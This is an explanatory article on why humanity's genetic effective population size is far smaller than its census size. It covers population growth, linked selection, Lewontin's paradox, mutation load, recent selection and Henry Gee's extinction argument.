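Unequal numbers of men and women matter even less. If reproduction is otherwise random, the effective size is

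Ne = 4 × Nf × Nm / (Nf + Nm)

where Nf and Nm are the numbers of females and males. Waples calculates that a population with 70% of one sex and 30% of the other still has an effective size of 84% of its census size. Even at nine to one, the figure is 36%. Polygamy could have a similar effect by leaving many men without children, although men and women are about equally common. Families can also lose several children to the same disease or famine. Waples explains that when siblings tend to live or die together, the variance in surviving offspring rises and Ne falls.

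Estimates from human populations are consistent with this. In 1995 Richard Frankham surveyed 192 published ratios of effective to census size from 102 species. They ranged from about one in a million for Pacific oysters to 0.994 for humans, with an average of 0.34. A ratio of 0.994 would follow if the variance in family size was about 1% larger than the mean. A study of Inuit genealogies found a lower ratio of 0.6 to 0.7 for most of the genome, with 0.7 to 0.9 for mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and 0.5 for the Y chromosome, which sons inherit from their fathers. These differences would be expected if the number of children varied more among men than among women.

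These ratios do not contradict the global figure of one in 400,000, which compares today's head count with drift over hundreds of thousands of years. They compare a population's size with the drift that occurs while its members are having children. If the Inuit ratio applied to the whole world, eight billion people would have a recent effective size of around five billion.

Frankham also calculated that the ratio of effective to census size averages about 0.1 when fluctuations in population size, variation in family size and unequal sex ratios are all included. Waples would object that the artefact described above accounts for part of the fluctuations' effect. But even a ratio of 0.1 would give today's population an effective size of 800 million, still 40,000 times too large.

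Counting children and people past reproductive age widens the gap a little further. The press figure of 55,500 early humans is based on three people for every breeding individual. Together, age and unequal reproduction plausibly account for a factor of two to ten in the gap.

### How many people lived in the Pleistocene?

How much of the gap we can attribute to population growth depends on how many people were alive while most of today's genetic diversity was accumulating, and that number is not well known.

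One genetic estimate starts with an effective size of 10,000 to 30,000 about 130,000 years ago and assumes ten people for each effective individual, which gives a census size of 100,000 to 300,000. The press reports assumed three people for each. Because both ratios are assumptions, these estimates can't be used to measure how far ancient head counts exceeded the effective size.

Archaeological estimates are more independent and tend to be higher. *Local Extinction and Recolonization, Species Effective Population Size, and Modern Human Origins* (Eller, Hawks and Relethford, 2004) cites a range of 500,000 to one million. Another approach multiplies the area of habitable land by the population density of recent hunter-gatherers. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, Africa, Eurasia and the joined landmass of Australia and New Guinea had about 77 million square kilometres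 of habitable land. This land would have held 9.4 million people at the mean density in one large dataset, 0.12 people per square kilometre, and 3.4 million at the median density. Humans had already spread across several continents by the last ice age, so these two figures are a poor guide to most of the last million years.

The table divides the gap of 400,000 between growth and everything else, for three possible head counts.

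| Typical number of people before the expansion | Growth to eight billion | Gap left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 55,500 | 144,000-fold | about 3-fold |
| 200,000 | 40,000-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 million | 8,000-fold | 50-fold |

Growth is therefore the largest cause in each case, accounting for about 70% to 92% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Age and unequal reproduction could explain a remaining factor of three, and perhaps ten, but probably not 50.

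### Local extinction and recolonisation

In the multiregional model of human origins, modern humans evolved in connected populations across much of the Old World. Critics argued that this would have required far more people than an effective size of 10,000 allows.

Division into many groups does not by itself explain the low effective size. If every group survives and exchanges a few migrants with the others, the division delays coalescence and so tends to raise the species' effective size. Eller and colleagues accept that such models cannot reconcile an effective size of 10,000 with a census size of 500,000 or more. But those models omit the possibility that whole groups died out and people from other groups resettled their land.

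A simplified example shows how much the extinction and replacement of groups could lower the effective size. Suppose 500,000 people live in 1,000 groups of 500. In each generation, 2.5% of the groups die out, and a few related people from one other group replace each of them. Trace two gene copies from different groups back in time. In any generation, there is a 5% chance that one of the two groups has just been refounded, and a 1 in 999 chance that the founders came from the other copy's group. The ancestors of the two copies therefore end up in the same group with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per generation. Once they are in the same group, they soon reach a common ancestor, because each group descends from so few founders. The average time back to that ancestor is a little over 20,000 generations. This time equals 2Ne, so the effective size is only about 10,000.

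The example works only if very few people move between established groups. Otherwise the two lines of descent could separate again before they met. Using more detailed models, Eller and colleagues likewise show that extinction and recolonisation can reconcile a large census size with an effective size of 10,000 only if migration was low, founders were few or closely related, and groups differed greatly in their genes.

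It is unclear whether ancient humans lived this way. Eller and colleagues say the ethnographic and archaeological evidence is insufficient to decide. Hamilton and Walker, who built a model of local extinctions from ethnographic data, also describe these processes as poorly understood in traditional human populations. Most genetic variation today lies within populations rather than between them. The hypothesis requires the opposite pattern in the past, though later growth and migration could have erased it.

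*Population level extinction in human prehistory readings, part 1*, a university blog post, quotes a passage in which Eller and colleagues consider whether falling extinction rates among groups partly explain the rise in effective size late in the Pleistocene. If so, effective size could have risen because groups survived longer, even if there were no more people than before.

Larger-scale extinctions may also have contributed to the gap between census and effective size. As the dispute over the bottleneck 900,000 years ago showed, the people who left ancient tools and fossils may not be ancestors of anyone alive. Archaeologists include people without living descendants in ancient populations, but those people contributed nothing to the diversity from which geneticists estimate Ne.

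### Selection at linked sites

Geneticists call the effect of selection on neutral DNA nearby linked selection. It reduces diversity in two main ways.

In genetic hitchhiking, a beneficial mutation spreads through the population and carries the surrounding stretch of DNA with it. Everyone who inherits the mutation also inherits that stretch from the genome copy where the mutation first occurred, so other versions of the stretch become rare or disappear. In background selection, harmful mutations die out and take nearby neutral variants with them. Fewer genome copies then contribute DNA to distant generations, much as if the population were smaller.

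Recombination limits both effects by separating neutral variants from their neighbours. Under a standard model of background selection, the share of diversity that remains is

exp(−U/L)

where U is the number of new harmful mutations per person per generation. L is the length of the genome in Morgans, a unit that corresponds to an average of one crossover per generation. If U is 1.6, a genome of 3 Morgans keeps about 59% of its diversity, while a genome of 30 Morgans keeps about 95%.

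In the model, harmful mutations are spread evenly along the genome, but they actually cluster around genes and other functional DNA. An analysis that accounted for their location in humans estimated that selection had reduced average diversity on the chromosomes other than X and Y by 19% to 26%. Without this reduction, an effective size of 20,000 would have been about 25,000 to 27,000. Later work attributes nearly all of the effect to background selection. The size of the reduction also depends on population history. In the regions where background selection is strongest, people outside Africa have lost proportionally more diversity than Africans.

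Even at the upper end of this range, linked selection accounts for a factor of less than 1.4.

### Lewontin's paradox

Effective size falls far below census size in many other species, and the shortfall is usually greatest in the most abundant ones. If the two sizes matched, a species with a thousand times as many members as another would have up to a thousand times as much genetic diversity. In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that diversity varies far less than this. Taken at face value, the diversity measured at the time implied that humans, mice, fruit flies and horseshoe crabs all had population sizes within a factor of four of each other. Biologists call this mismatch between census size and diversity Lewontin's paradox.

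Buffalo compared census size with genetic diversity in 172 animal species. Most of these species have never been counted, so he estimated each one's census size by predicting its population density from its body size and multiplying that by the area of its range. Census sizes varied over 12 orders of magnitude, but diversity varied over only three. Across the species, a tenfold increase in census size went with only a 13% increase in diversity.

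Linked selection seems a natural explanation, because it could reduce diversity more in abundant species. *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* supports this view, reporting that selection removes more diversity in species with large ranges and small bodies, which tend to be abundant. To test whether the effect could be large enough, Buffalo assumed that every species experienced selection as strong as in *Drosophila melanogaster*, a fruit fly in which linked selection is known to be powerful. He then calculated how much diversity would remain if effective size otherwise equalled census size.

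The model predicted much more diversity than is observed in species with between 10,000 and 10 million members. These species have long genetic maps, and hence plenty of recombination, so selection had little effect on them in the model. Making selection ten times stronger did not help, because the model then predicted too little diversity in the most abundant species. The census sizes are crude, and Buffalo's estimate for the lynx is about 100 times too high, but errors of that size would not remove a mismatch that spans so many orders of magnitude.

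Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *How can we resolve Lewontin's Paradox?*, agree that selection must play some part but is probably not a sufficient explanation. They emphasise changes in population size. Many species may have far less diversity than their present numbers would eventually produce, either because they have expanded recently or because repeated population crashes keep reducing it.

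Other proposed explanations would explain little of the gap in humans. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate over how much selection shapes molecular evolution, mentions that abundant species may have lower mutation rates. This would narrow the differences in diversity between species, but estimates of human effective size already use the human mutation rate. *Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* argues from plant genomes that standard methods miss some diversity. Even if this were true of humans, actual diversity could be at most 750 times the measured value, since diversity cannot exceed 75%. *Beyond recombination* suggests that species that rarely reproduce sexually have less diversity than their numbers would predict, but this does not apply to humans. The paper also acknowledges that the paradox remains unresolved.

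Humans are unusual mainly because we know when they became so numerous. Buffalo's method estimates how many animals of a given size would normally live in a given area, so it greatly underestimates the human population. By this estimate, humans fall among species with 10,000 to 10 million members, and their genetic diversity is not exceptional. Only a few species in his data, including the lynx and the wolverine, had a diversity below about 0.0003, less than a third of the human level.

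The gap between census and effective size is even larger in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, which has a diversity of about 0.01 and an estimated population of more than 100 trillion. With a mutation rate of between one in a billion and one in 100 million, its census size would be at least 40 million times its effective size. Charlesworth and Jensen's explanation might also apply to the fly, but biologists have no record of its past numbers to test this. For humans, historical and archaeological evidence shows that the population has grown at least a thousandfold in the last 400 generations, which is far too recent for diversity to have caught up.

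## What has population growth changed in human genomes?

Population growth has added a vast number of rare variants to human genomes but has hardly affected the common ones. Overall diversity depends mainly on common variants, so it has risen by only about 1% since farming began.

### Why growth produces rare variants

Suppose geneticists sequence the same 12,000 DNA positions on five genome copies and find 25 variants. The new allele is on one copy at 12 of these positions, on two copies at 6, on three at 4 and on four at 3. The counts 12, 6, 4 and 3 are the site frequency spectrum of the sample. A population with a constant effective size of 20,000 and a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million would produce these counts on average. A singleton is a variant that appears on only one copy in the sample.

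Now suppose the same population became enormous 400 generations ago, around the beginning of farming. Two copies would hardly ever have a common ancestor within those 400 generations, so each of the five lines of descent would run separately back to the start of the growth, and any mutation on it since then would be a singleton. Before the growth, the family tree would look the same as in a population that never grew. Ewing and Jensen (2014), in *Distinguishing neutral from deleterious mutations in growing populations*, describe such trees as star-like because their outermost branches are long compared with the inner ones.

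This effect is too small to notice in a sample of five, which has only 0.3 extra mutations on average (5 × 400 × 12,000 × 0.0000000125). But the number of extra singletons grows in proportion to the number of copies sampled, while the number of older variants grows only with the logarithm of that number. The table shows the result for larger samples.

| Genome copies in the sample | Variants without growth | Extra singletons due to growth | Share of singletons without growth | Share of singletons with growth |
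|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.3 | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 62 | 6 | 19% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 60 | 13% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 600 | 10% | 85% |

Real growth was more gradual, so some people in a large sample share a recent ancestor and the variants they inherited from that person, though these variants are still rare.

Alleles that were common before the growth barely change in frequency, because drift is weak in a large population. With an effective size of five million, 400 generations of drift would typically move an allele at 50% by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly as much as one generation of drift would in a population of 10,000.

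### What large samples found

Early studies of human population history sampled too few people to detect recent growth. According to R&D World's *Population Explosion Produced Surprising Number of Rare Gene Variants*, some earlier models sampled 62 people or fewer. In 2012, Alon Keinan and Andrew Clark modelled a sample of 10,000 people from a rapidly growing population. They found far more rare variants than earlier studies had, most of which arose within the last 2,500 years.

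Tennessen, Bigham and colleagues reported a similar excess in real DNA the same year, in *Evolution and Functional Impact of Rare Coding Variation from Deep Sequencing* (2012). They sequenced 15,585 genes in 2,440 people, nearly all European Americans or African Americans, and found about 503,000 variants. Of these, 86% had a frequency below 0.5%, and 57% were singletons.

Variants with frequencies below 0.5% accounted for only about 4% of the diversity in these genes. Two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ at a variant of frequency x with probability 2x(1 − x), so one variant at 50% contributes as much to diversity as about 250 variants at 0.1%. For the same reason, most of the variants in any one person were common, even though most variants in the sample were rare.

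Tennessen and colleagues could explain the excess with a period of rapid growth that began 5,115 years ago. They estimated growth of 1.95% per generation for the European American sample and 1.66% for the African American one. At 25 years per generation, the growth in their European model would have raised the effective size from 9,208 to about half a million.

However, natural selection also keeps harmful alleles rare, so a sample of genes contains many rare variants even if the population never grew. Mixing people of different ancestries can also distort the spectrum. Gazave, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Neutral genomic regions refine models of recent rapid human population growth*, tried to avoid both problems. They chose 15 regions at least 100,000 positions away from any gene and sequenced them in 493 people of similar north-western European ancestry. Singletons made up 38% of the variants,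 far more than the 14% expected in a population of constant size, though the excess was smaller than in genes.

Their best estimate was that the effective size had grown by 3.4% per generation for 141 generations, from about 5,600 to 650,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 300,000 to 2.87 million for the final size. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Population Genomic Analysis of 962 Whole Genome Sequences of Humans*, later found about 25 million variants in the genomes of 962 European Americans, and 64% of the variants had a frequency below 1%. Models with recent growth fit the frequency spectrum better than the same models without it.

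Genetic estimates do not show the acceleration seen in census size. By PRB's figures, the world population has grown by about 22% per generation since 1650, compared with an average of about 2% since 8000 BCE. Gazave and colleagues tried models with two periods of growth at different rates, but none fit better than a single rate. They may have had too little data, although in simulations they had a better than 60% chance of detecting a wide range of plausible earlier growth rates. They also suggest that early farming made wealth more unequal, especially among men, and so increased the variation in how many children people had. Effective size might then have grown much more slowly than census size at first.

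### Why estimates of recent effective size keep rising

To estimate the effective size in recent generations, geneticists need gene copies that coalesce within those generations, and a small sample contains hardly any. If the effective size is one million, any two copies have a 1 in two million chance of coalescing in a given generation. A sample of 62 people has 124 copies, which form 7,626 pairs, so the first coalescence takes about 260 generations on average. A sample of 2,440 people has nearly 12 million pairs and initially about six coalescences per generation. Geneticists may be able to tell from the smaller sample that the recent population was large, but they can't estimate its size.

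Assumptions about earlier history can matter as much as sample size. When Gazave and colleagues assumed an effective size of 10,000 before the growth, they estimated a final size of 5.2 million, with a confidence interval from 800,000 to 300 million. When they instead estimated the earlier size from the same DNA data, the final size fell to 650,000. This helps explain why a sample of 493 people gave a higher estimate than one of 2,440.

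Models based on these samples predicted too few rare variants in a larger one. *Mutation Rate Variation is a Primary Determinant of the Distribution* tested them on 33,750 people of European ancestry and reports that 75% to 78% of variants were rare, after excluding a type of position that mutates unusually often. The models from Gazave's and Tennessen's groups predicted only about 60%. A model based on 11,000 people predicted 75%. Adjusting that model's final period of growth to fit the highest observed share gave a current effective size of about 4.0 million.

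Geneticists now have much larger samples. Kar, Moldovan and colleagues (2026), in *Inference of elevated mutation rates and variant effects using 700k exomes*, analysed the protein-coding DNA of 730,947 people and found millions of rare variants, many of which had arisen more than once through separate mutations. *Estimation of demography and mutation rates from one million haploid genomes* points out that most methods in population genetics assume that all copies of a new allele in a sample descend from a single mutation. If two people carry the same allele because of separate mutations, such a method treats them as relatives and may misjudge how fast the population grew.

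These figures are the end points of simplified growth curves for particular ancestries, mostly European, so none of them is the current effective size of the world population. They are far below the roughly five billion that the Inuit ratio implies for the whole world, but even 650,000 is more than 30 times the long-term effective size.

### How many new mutations does a large population supply?

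Eight billion people have 16 billion copies of most DNA positions. At a mutation rate of 1.25 in 100 million, about 200 people alive today have a new mutation, one that their parents did not inherit, at any given position. Other estimates of the rate give similar numbers, from about 175 to 205 people. *Estimating evolutionary and demographic parameters via ARG-derived IBD* gives a rate of 1.27 in 100 million from population data and 1.1 to 1.2 as the usual range from families.

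An ideal population of 20,000 would have a new mutation at a given position only once every 2,000 generations, or about 54,000 years. Today, almost every single-letter change that is compatible with life probably exists in somebody. Each of the three possible changes at a position has arisen in about 67 living people on average, and even a change ten times less likely than average would probably have arisen in several.

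A person has about 70 new mutations but many more very rare variants. Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, calculated how many variants in one more person's genome would be absent from everyone sequenced before. They considered only heterozygous positions, where the person's two copies differ. In a population of constant size, the share that is new after n people is 2/(2n + 1), or about 1/n, which is 0.01% after 10,000 people.

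With recent growth, the share of new variants in each additional genome falls much more slowly than in a population of constant size. In regions far from genes, Gao and Keinan found that the share was 0.76% after 492 people had been sequenced, compared with 0.20% expected at constant size. Their growth model predicts 0.24% after 10,000 people, or about 6,000 new variants in the next genome. This is about 18 times as many as in a model with the same earlier bottlenecks but no recent growth. Nearly all of these variants would be inherited, since only about 70 would be the person's own mutations.

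A disproportionate number of the new variants are also likely to be harmful. In a sample of about 4,300 people, 0.6% of heterozygous variants that leave a protein unchanged were found in nobody else, compared with 4.5% of those that cut a protein short.

### Has growth made people genetically less healthy?

Keinan and Clark suggested that the many rare variants that arose recently might contribute to the risk of complex diseases. A Wired report on the ages of more than a million variants, quoted in Collins's *A flood of new genetic variation*, went further, saying that new variation was accumulating so fast that natural selection "hasn't caught up yet".

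The number of harmful variants in the population has certainly increased, but a person's health depends on how many they carry and how harmful those variants are. Simons, Turchin and colleagues (2013) argue in *The deleterious mutation load is insensitive to recent population history* that recent growth has hardly changed this individual burden, which geneticists call mutation load.

Suppose an allele lowers fitness by 1% in people with two copies and 0.5% in people with one. While the allele is rare, each generation selection removes about 0.5% of its copies and mutation adds new ones at a rate of 1.25 in 100 million. These balance when the allele's frequency is 0.0000000125 / 0.005, or 2.5 in a million. If a million positions in the genome could mutate in this way, each person would carry five such alleles on average.

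This calculation does not use population size. In a population of 10,000, most of the million positions would have no harmful allele. In a population of eight billion, each position would have about 40,000 copies of a harmful allele. But the average person in either population would carry five. Growth increases the number of positions with harmful alleles and lowers the average frequency of the alleles at those positions, and the two effects cancel out.

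This reasoning applies to alleles that do some harm in a single copy and reduce fitness by at least about 0.1%. Milder alleles can drift to a frequency of 100%, which happens less often in a larger population. Growth should therefore reduce the load in the long run, but this takes far longer than the few hundred generations since growth began. If an allele does harm only in people with two copies, growth slightly reduces the load even in the short run.

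Lohmueller (2014) reached the same conclusion with simulations in *The Impact of Population Demography and Selection on the Genetic Architecture*. In one of them, a population grew a hundredfold 80 generations ago. The share of gene variants that change a protein rose from 52.8% to 54.8%, but the load was the same as without growth.

Simons and colleagues also checked their predictions against the genes of 2,217 African Americans and 4,298 European Americans. They sorted variants into five classes, from those outside protein-coding DNA to those that software rated as probably damaging. The average frequency of new alleles fell from 2.8% in the first class to 0.6% in the last, as expected if selection acts against harmful alleles. Within each class, the averages for the two groups were almost identical, so people in both groups carried about the same number of these alleles.

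This is good evidence about the bottleneck outside Africa, which affected the two groups differently. It is weaker evidence about growth, because both populations grew rapidly and there is no comparable human population that did not. The claim that growth has little effect therefore rests mainly on the theory and the simulations.

Earlier comparisons had found differences between the two groups, partly because the software tended to rate a variant as harmless if the new allele was the one in the standard human reference genome. The differences disappeared after Simons and colleagues corrected for this bias. *The impact of recent population history on the deleterious mutation load* (Simons and Sella, 2016) attributes the wider confusion to the use of different statistics for load. A study that measures the share of variants that are harmful may well find an increase after growth, as in Lohmueller's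 simulation, even if nobody carries a greater burden.

However, Ewing and Jensen describe simulations by another group in which growth increased the number of harmful mutations per person but made them milder on average. Having more mutations does not necessarily reduce fitness more if each has a smaller effect.

*Whole-Exome Sequencing Reveals a Rapid Change in the Frequency* compared French Canadians, whose population expanded rapidly from a small number of settlers, with people in France. It found that both groups carried similar numbers of new alleles, but the French Canadians' new alleles tended to be at positions where a change is more likely to do harm. This could mean that French Canadians carry a greater burden of harmful alleles, but the small number of settlers could also have contributed, because strong drift in a founding population can make some harmful alleles common.

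Other questions also affect estimates of load, including how much harm an allele does in a single copy and how its effects depend on other genes and the environment (Henn 2015). If medical treatment allows people with a harmful allele to have as many children as others, selection no longer removes it, and the load can rise in a population of any size.

Population growth affects the genetics of diseases that greatly reduce the number of children people have. Simons and colleagues calculated that, among alleles that reduce fitness by 1%, those with a frequency below 0.1% account for 65% of the genetic variation in disease risk in European Americans and 80% in African Americans, compared with 25% in a population of constant size. Patients with the same disease are therefore more likely to have different mutations, which makes the causes harder to find.

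### Has selection had time to respond?

A new beneficial allele takes a long time to spread through a large population. If each copy gives an advantage of s, the ratio of the allele's frequency to that of the alternative grows by a factor of about e^s per generation. To go from a single copy to all but one of the 2N copies, this ratio has to grow by a factor of about (2N)². The time this takes is approximately

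T ≈ (2/s) × ln(2N)

A new allele with an advantage of 1% takes about 2,000 generations, or 54,000 years, to spread through a population of 10,000, and about 4,700 generations, or 127,000 years, to spread through one of eight billion. Only about 400 generations have passed since farming began, and only 10 since 1750, so such an allele could not have spread through the whole population in either period.

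But change can be much faster if many people already carry the allele. The table shows the frequency an allele would reach after 400 generations of selection from three starting points. It doesn't include drift, so the column for a single new copy applies only to alleles that survive their first generations.

| Advantage of each copy | Starting as one new copy among five million people | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
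|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00007% | 7% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.0005% | 36% | 86% |
| 2% | 0.03% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Selection can also change a trait by slightly shifting the frequencies of many alleles, which geneticists call polygenic adaptation. Suppose 1,000 positions affect a trait equally, each with one allele that increases it and one that decreases it, both at 50% frequency. If the frequency of the increasing allele rises to 51% at every position, the average person has 20 more of these alleles. The standard deviation between people is about 22 alleles, so the population average has moved by 0.9 standard deviations.

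Population growth speeds up adaptation by supplying more mutations. Most new beneficial alleles disappear by chance while they are rare. Their chance of surviving is about twice their selective advantage, or 2% for an advantage of 1%. In an ideal population of 10,000, a particular single-letter change with that advantage would arise and survive only once in about 600,000 generations, or 16 million years. In an ideal population of eight billion, this would happen more than once per generation, although each new mutation would start at a much lower frequency.

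John Hawks and colleagues argued in 2007 that this larger supply had greatly accelerated human adaptation. They searched 3.9 million variants for long stretches of DNA that selection seemed to have made common in the last 40,000 years. They found so many that adaptation could not always have been this fast, because the constant spread of beneficial alleles would have reduced human diversity to a tenth of its actual level or less. Hawks explains in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* that their model had early growth in Africa by 35,000 years ago and a much larger expansion with farming after 5,000 years ago. The early growth fit their evidence that selection had accelerated earlier in Africa than elsewhere.

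The evidence for acceleration is indirect, however. Recombination gradually breaks up the long stretches that the search relied on, so recent selection is easier to detect than older selection. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration.

Ancient DNA provides a more direct test because geneticists can measure allele frequencies in people who lived at different times. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the last 14,000 years with 6,510 living people. They looked for alleles whose frequency had changed more consistently over time than migration and drift could explain, and found 347 regions of the genome with a probability of selection above 99%. One allele that increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from about 0% to 20% in 4,000 years. If it started at 0.1%, reaching 20% would require a selective advantage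 of nearly 4% per copy.

There are also signs of polygenic adaptation. A genetic score that predicts body fat in living people fell by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years. It is hard to know how this change affected people at the time, because researchers build such scores using data from people who live in modern conditions, and the same alleles may have had different effects in ancient farmers.

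Selection has therefore had time to change human populations since farming began, especially through alleles that were already common or had large effects. It is less clear how much of this change is due to population growth. Farming also changed people's diets and exposed them to new diseases, which would have made different alleles advantageous even if the population had stayed the same size. Selection has had almost no time to act on mutations that arose after 1750, when the population was still below one billion. In 10 generations, even an allele with a 10% advantage would become less than three times as common.

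## Does low genetic diversity undercut population growth as evidence of evolutionary success?

Low genetic diversity shows how recent the growth of the human population is, but it does not negate that growth. How much the recency matters depends on how we define success. Eight billion people are a success in present numbers, whatever their effective population size. The growth is much weaker evidence of success on measures that account for time or compare alleles with each other.

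### What could evolutionary success mean?

The volume *Human Success* includes philosophers and scientists who disagree about this. In the introduction, its editors, Desmond and Ramsey (2023), argue that a species' success can be measured in many ways and that different species do well on different measures. Hardly any other large animal comes close to humans in population size or ecological dominance, but tardigrades, which are tiny eight-legged animals, are also very numerous and widespread.

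Modern humans rank lower if success is measured by how long a species has lasted. In *Human Success*, a review of the volume, Buskell notes that horseshoe crabs have existed since the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago. *Homo erectus* lasted almost two million years, while the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 315,000 years old. Buskell also stresses that a species' success depends on what it is compared with. He praises a chapter by the anthropologist Susan Antón, who thinks other primates are the wrong comparison because human ancestors left the typical primate way of life nearly two million years ago. Modern humans look less remarkable when compared with *Homo erectus*, which also spread across continents.

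We could also measure evolutionary success by counting descendant species. *Homo sapiens* has none so far. *Homo erectus* is extinct, but according to Gee's *The life and death of the human species*, it gave rise to Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans, among others.

Two other measures of evolutionary success are relevant to the gap between census and effective size. One is cumulative births, the number of individuals ever born, which increases with both a species' population size and how long it survives. The other is the spread of some alleles at the expense of others, which is closest to what natural selection does within a species.

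These measures can conflict, and McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, doubts that anyone could combine them into an overall score, because evolution promotes many things and we have no rule for weighing them. He also warns against changing standards halfway through an argument, for example by citing population growth as evidence of human success for most of history and then citing population control as further evidence. The first judges success by what evolution promotes and the second by what people want, and success by one standard is not evidence of success by the other.

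### Gee's case for human extinction

Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and an editor at the journal *Nature*, makes the most direct case that low diversity counts against human success. In *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct* (Scientific American, 2021), he argued that humans are "extraordinarily samey" because the population grew very quickly from a small one, and that a lack of genetic variation is never good for a species' survival. He also cited falling birth rates, declining sperm quality and extinction debt, the delayed extinction of a species after it has lost too much of its habitat.

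Gee's 2025 book, *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, predicts human extinction within 10,000 years. His summary of the book, *How Humanity Can Change Course From Inevitable Extinction*, claims that humans are inbred and therefore unusually prone to disease. The book's prologue dates the start of the decline to between 50,000 and 25,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* became the only surviving human species. On this view, a dominant species has no competitors left to beat and slowly loses to a changing environment. A population of eight billion would then be a brief peak and poor evidence that the species can persist.

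The genetic part of the argument is weak. Gee claimed in a 2021 article that a few troupes of wild chimpanzees have more genetic variation than all of humanity, and he has since said that a single troupe in West Africa does. But western chimpanzees have about as little diversity as people outside Africa, so one troupe seems unlikely to have more than the whole human species. If variation means the number of different alleles, the claim is even less plausible, because almost every single-letter change compatible with life probably exists in some living person. Gee also relies on a bottleneck 900,000 years ago, for which the evidence is poor.

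Low diversity is also different from inbreeding. *End of the species* (Open Forum, 2025), a mostly admiring review, says the book uses the Habsburgs as a warning. This royal family often married relatives, including uncles and nieces. At any position in the genome, the child of an uncle and niece has a 1 in 8 chance of inheriting two copies of the same recent ancestor's DNA. In a randomly mating population with an effective size of five million, two copies have only a 1 in 10 million chance of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. Humans are genetically similar because they share ancestors from long ago, and most do not marry close relatives.

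A genetically uniform population may well be more vulnerable to some diseases. But Gee also blames farming, which brought people into close contact with animals and their infections, so his comparison with chimpanzees doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The human population also grew from about five million to eight billion despite disease and low diversity.

Falling fertility is a more serious threat to population size, but it has little to do with genetic diversity. Gee attributes it to contraception, the emancipation of women, later parenthood, economic pressure and possibly pollution. He expects the population to peak at 10 to 11 billion in the 2060s, then fall to eight billion by 2100 and perhaps one billion by 2300. The decline from 2100 to 2300 would halve the population about every 67 years. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 people would be left after another 1,300 years or so.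 But fertility would have to stay below replacement almost everywhere for all that time, and it is still above replacement in African countries, for which Open Forum gives an average of more than four children per woman in 2022.

The other dangers Gee describes, such as climate change and overuse of resources, don't depend on effective size either. Kirkus Reviews' *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* mentions humanity's reliance on a narrow range of food sources. A crop disease could be disastrous even for a genetically diverse population that relies on the crop.

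Genetics does not determine Gee's predicted extinction date either. Open Forum explains that he starts from a statistical argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If we live at a random moment in our species' history, there is a 95% chance that this moment is not in the first or last 2.5% of it. For a species that is 315,000 years old, that would leave between about 8,000 and 12 million years. Gee chooses a figure near the bottom of this range because he expects environmental collapse, and he admits to "suitable hand-waving". In December 2021 he had suggested a few hundred to 1,000 years, according to RNZ's *Why Homo sapiens are doomed to go extinct* (2021).

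### Is human effective size dangerously low?

Conservation biologists use the 50/500 rule, which Franklin proposed in 1980, as a rule of thumb for when effective size is dangerously low. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of western chimpanzees, explains that the short-term minimum of 50 limits the rise in inbreeding to 1% per generation. The global biodiversity framework uses the long-term minimum of 500.

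Frankham and colleagues have proposed doubling both thresholds. They argue that wild populations need an effective size of 100 to limit the loss of fitness from inbreeding to 10% over five generations, and 1,000 to protect their ability to adapt in the long term. Other geneticists consider the original thresholds sufficient.

A growing population can still fail these tests. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* estimates that otters in England and Wales have an effective size well below 500, and around 50 in many regions. But a population can fall short without being close to extinction. Hardly any livestock breeds reach 1,000, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*.

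Even the lower human estimate of 10,000 is ten times the strictest threshold, which is 1,000. Moreover, the thresholds concern recent effective size, and the low estimate of that for one European population is 650,000, or 650 times the strictest threshold.

Genetic thresholds leave out other dangers, such as bad years and chance deaths, so biologists also estimate the minimum number of individuals a population needs to survive these. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average of about 7,300 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. Neither kind of estimate suggests that a species of billions is close to extinction, although a global catastrophe could kill far more people than an ordinary bad year.

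The same thresholds raise a problem for Gee's proposal to increase genetic diversity by founding space colonies, each with at least 1,000 people and only occasional contact with the others. At the ratio of 0.6 to 0.7 from the Inuit genealogies, a colony of 1,000 would have an effective size of 600 to 700, below the stricter long-term threshold. The colonies would become genetically different from each other, but each would lose diversity far faster than the population on Earth does. Publishers Weekly's *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* makes a similar objection, noting that Gee himself warns about the dangers of isolated breeding groups, and calls his overall warning "unpersuasive". The Morning Star considers the colonies a vague and probably utopian idea.

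### When numbers recover but genomes do not

The whooping crane is a better example of how population growth can hide genetic damage. This North American bird probably once numbered more than 10,000, but hunting and habitat loss reduced it to about 20 in the 1940s. The roughly 840 alive today all descend from 16 birds.

*Persistent Genomic Erosion in Whooping Cranes Despite Demographic Recovery* (Fontsere, Speak and colleagues, 2025) compared genomes from 16 museum specimens dated 1867 to 1893 with genomes from 37 birds dated 2007 to 2020. The modern birds had 70% less heterozygosity and were more inbred. The bottleneck had removed some harmful alleles, but more of the remaining ones now occurred in two copies in the same bird, which can reduce its fitness. Fontsere and colleagues therefore oppose moving the species to a less endangered category, even though its numbers have increased about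 fiftyfold.

At 13 years per generation, only about ten generations separate the two groups of birds, so drift alone would explain a 70% loss only if the average effective size were four or five. The disappearance of whole local populations may explain part of the loss, because the museum specimens could include birds from populations that left no descendants.

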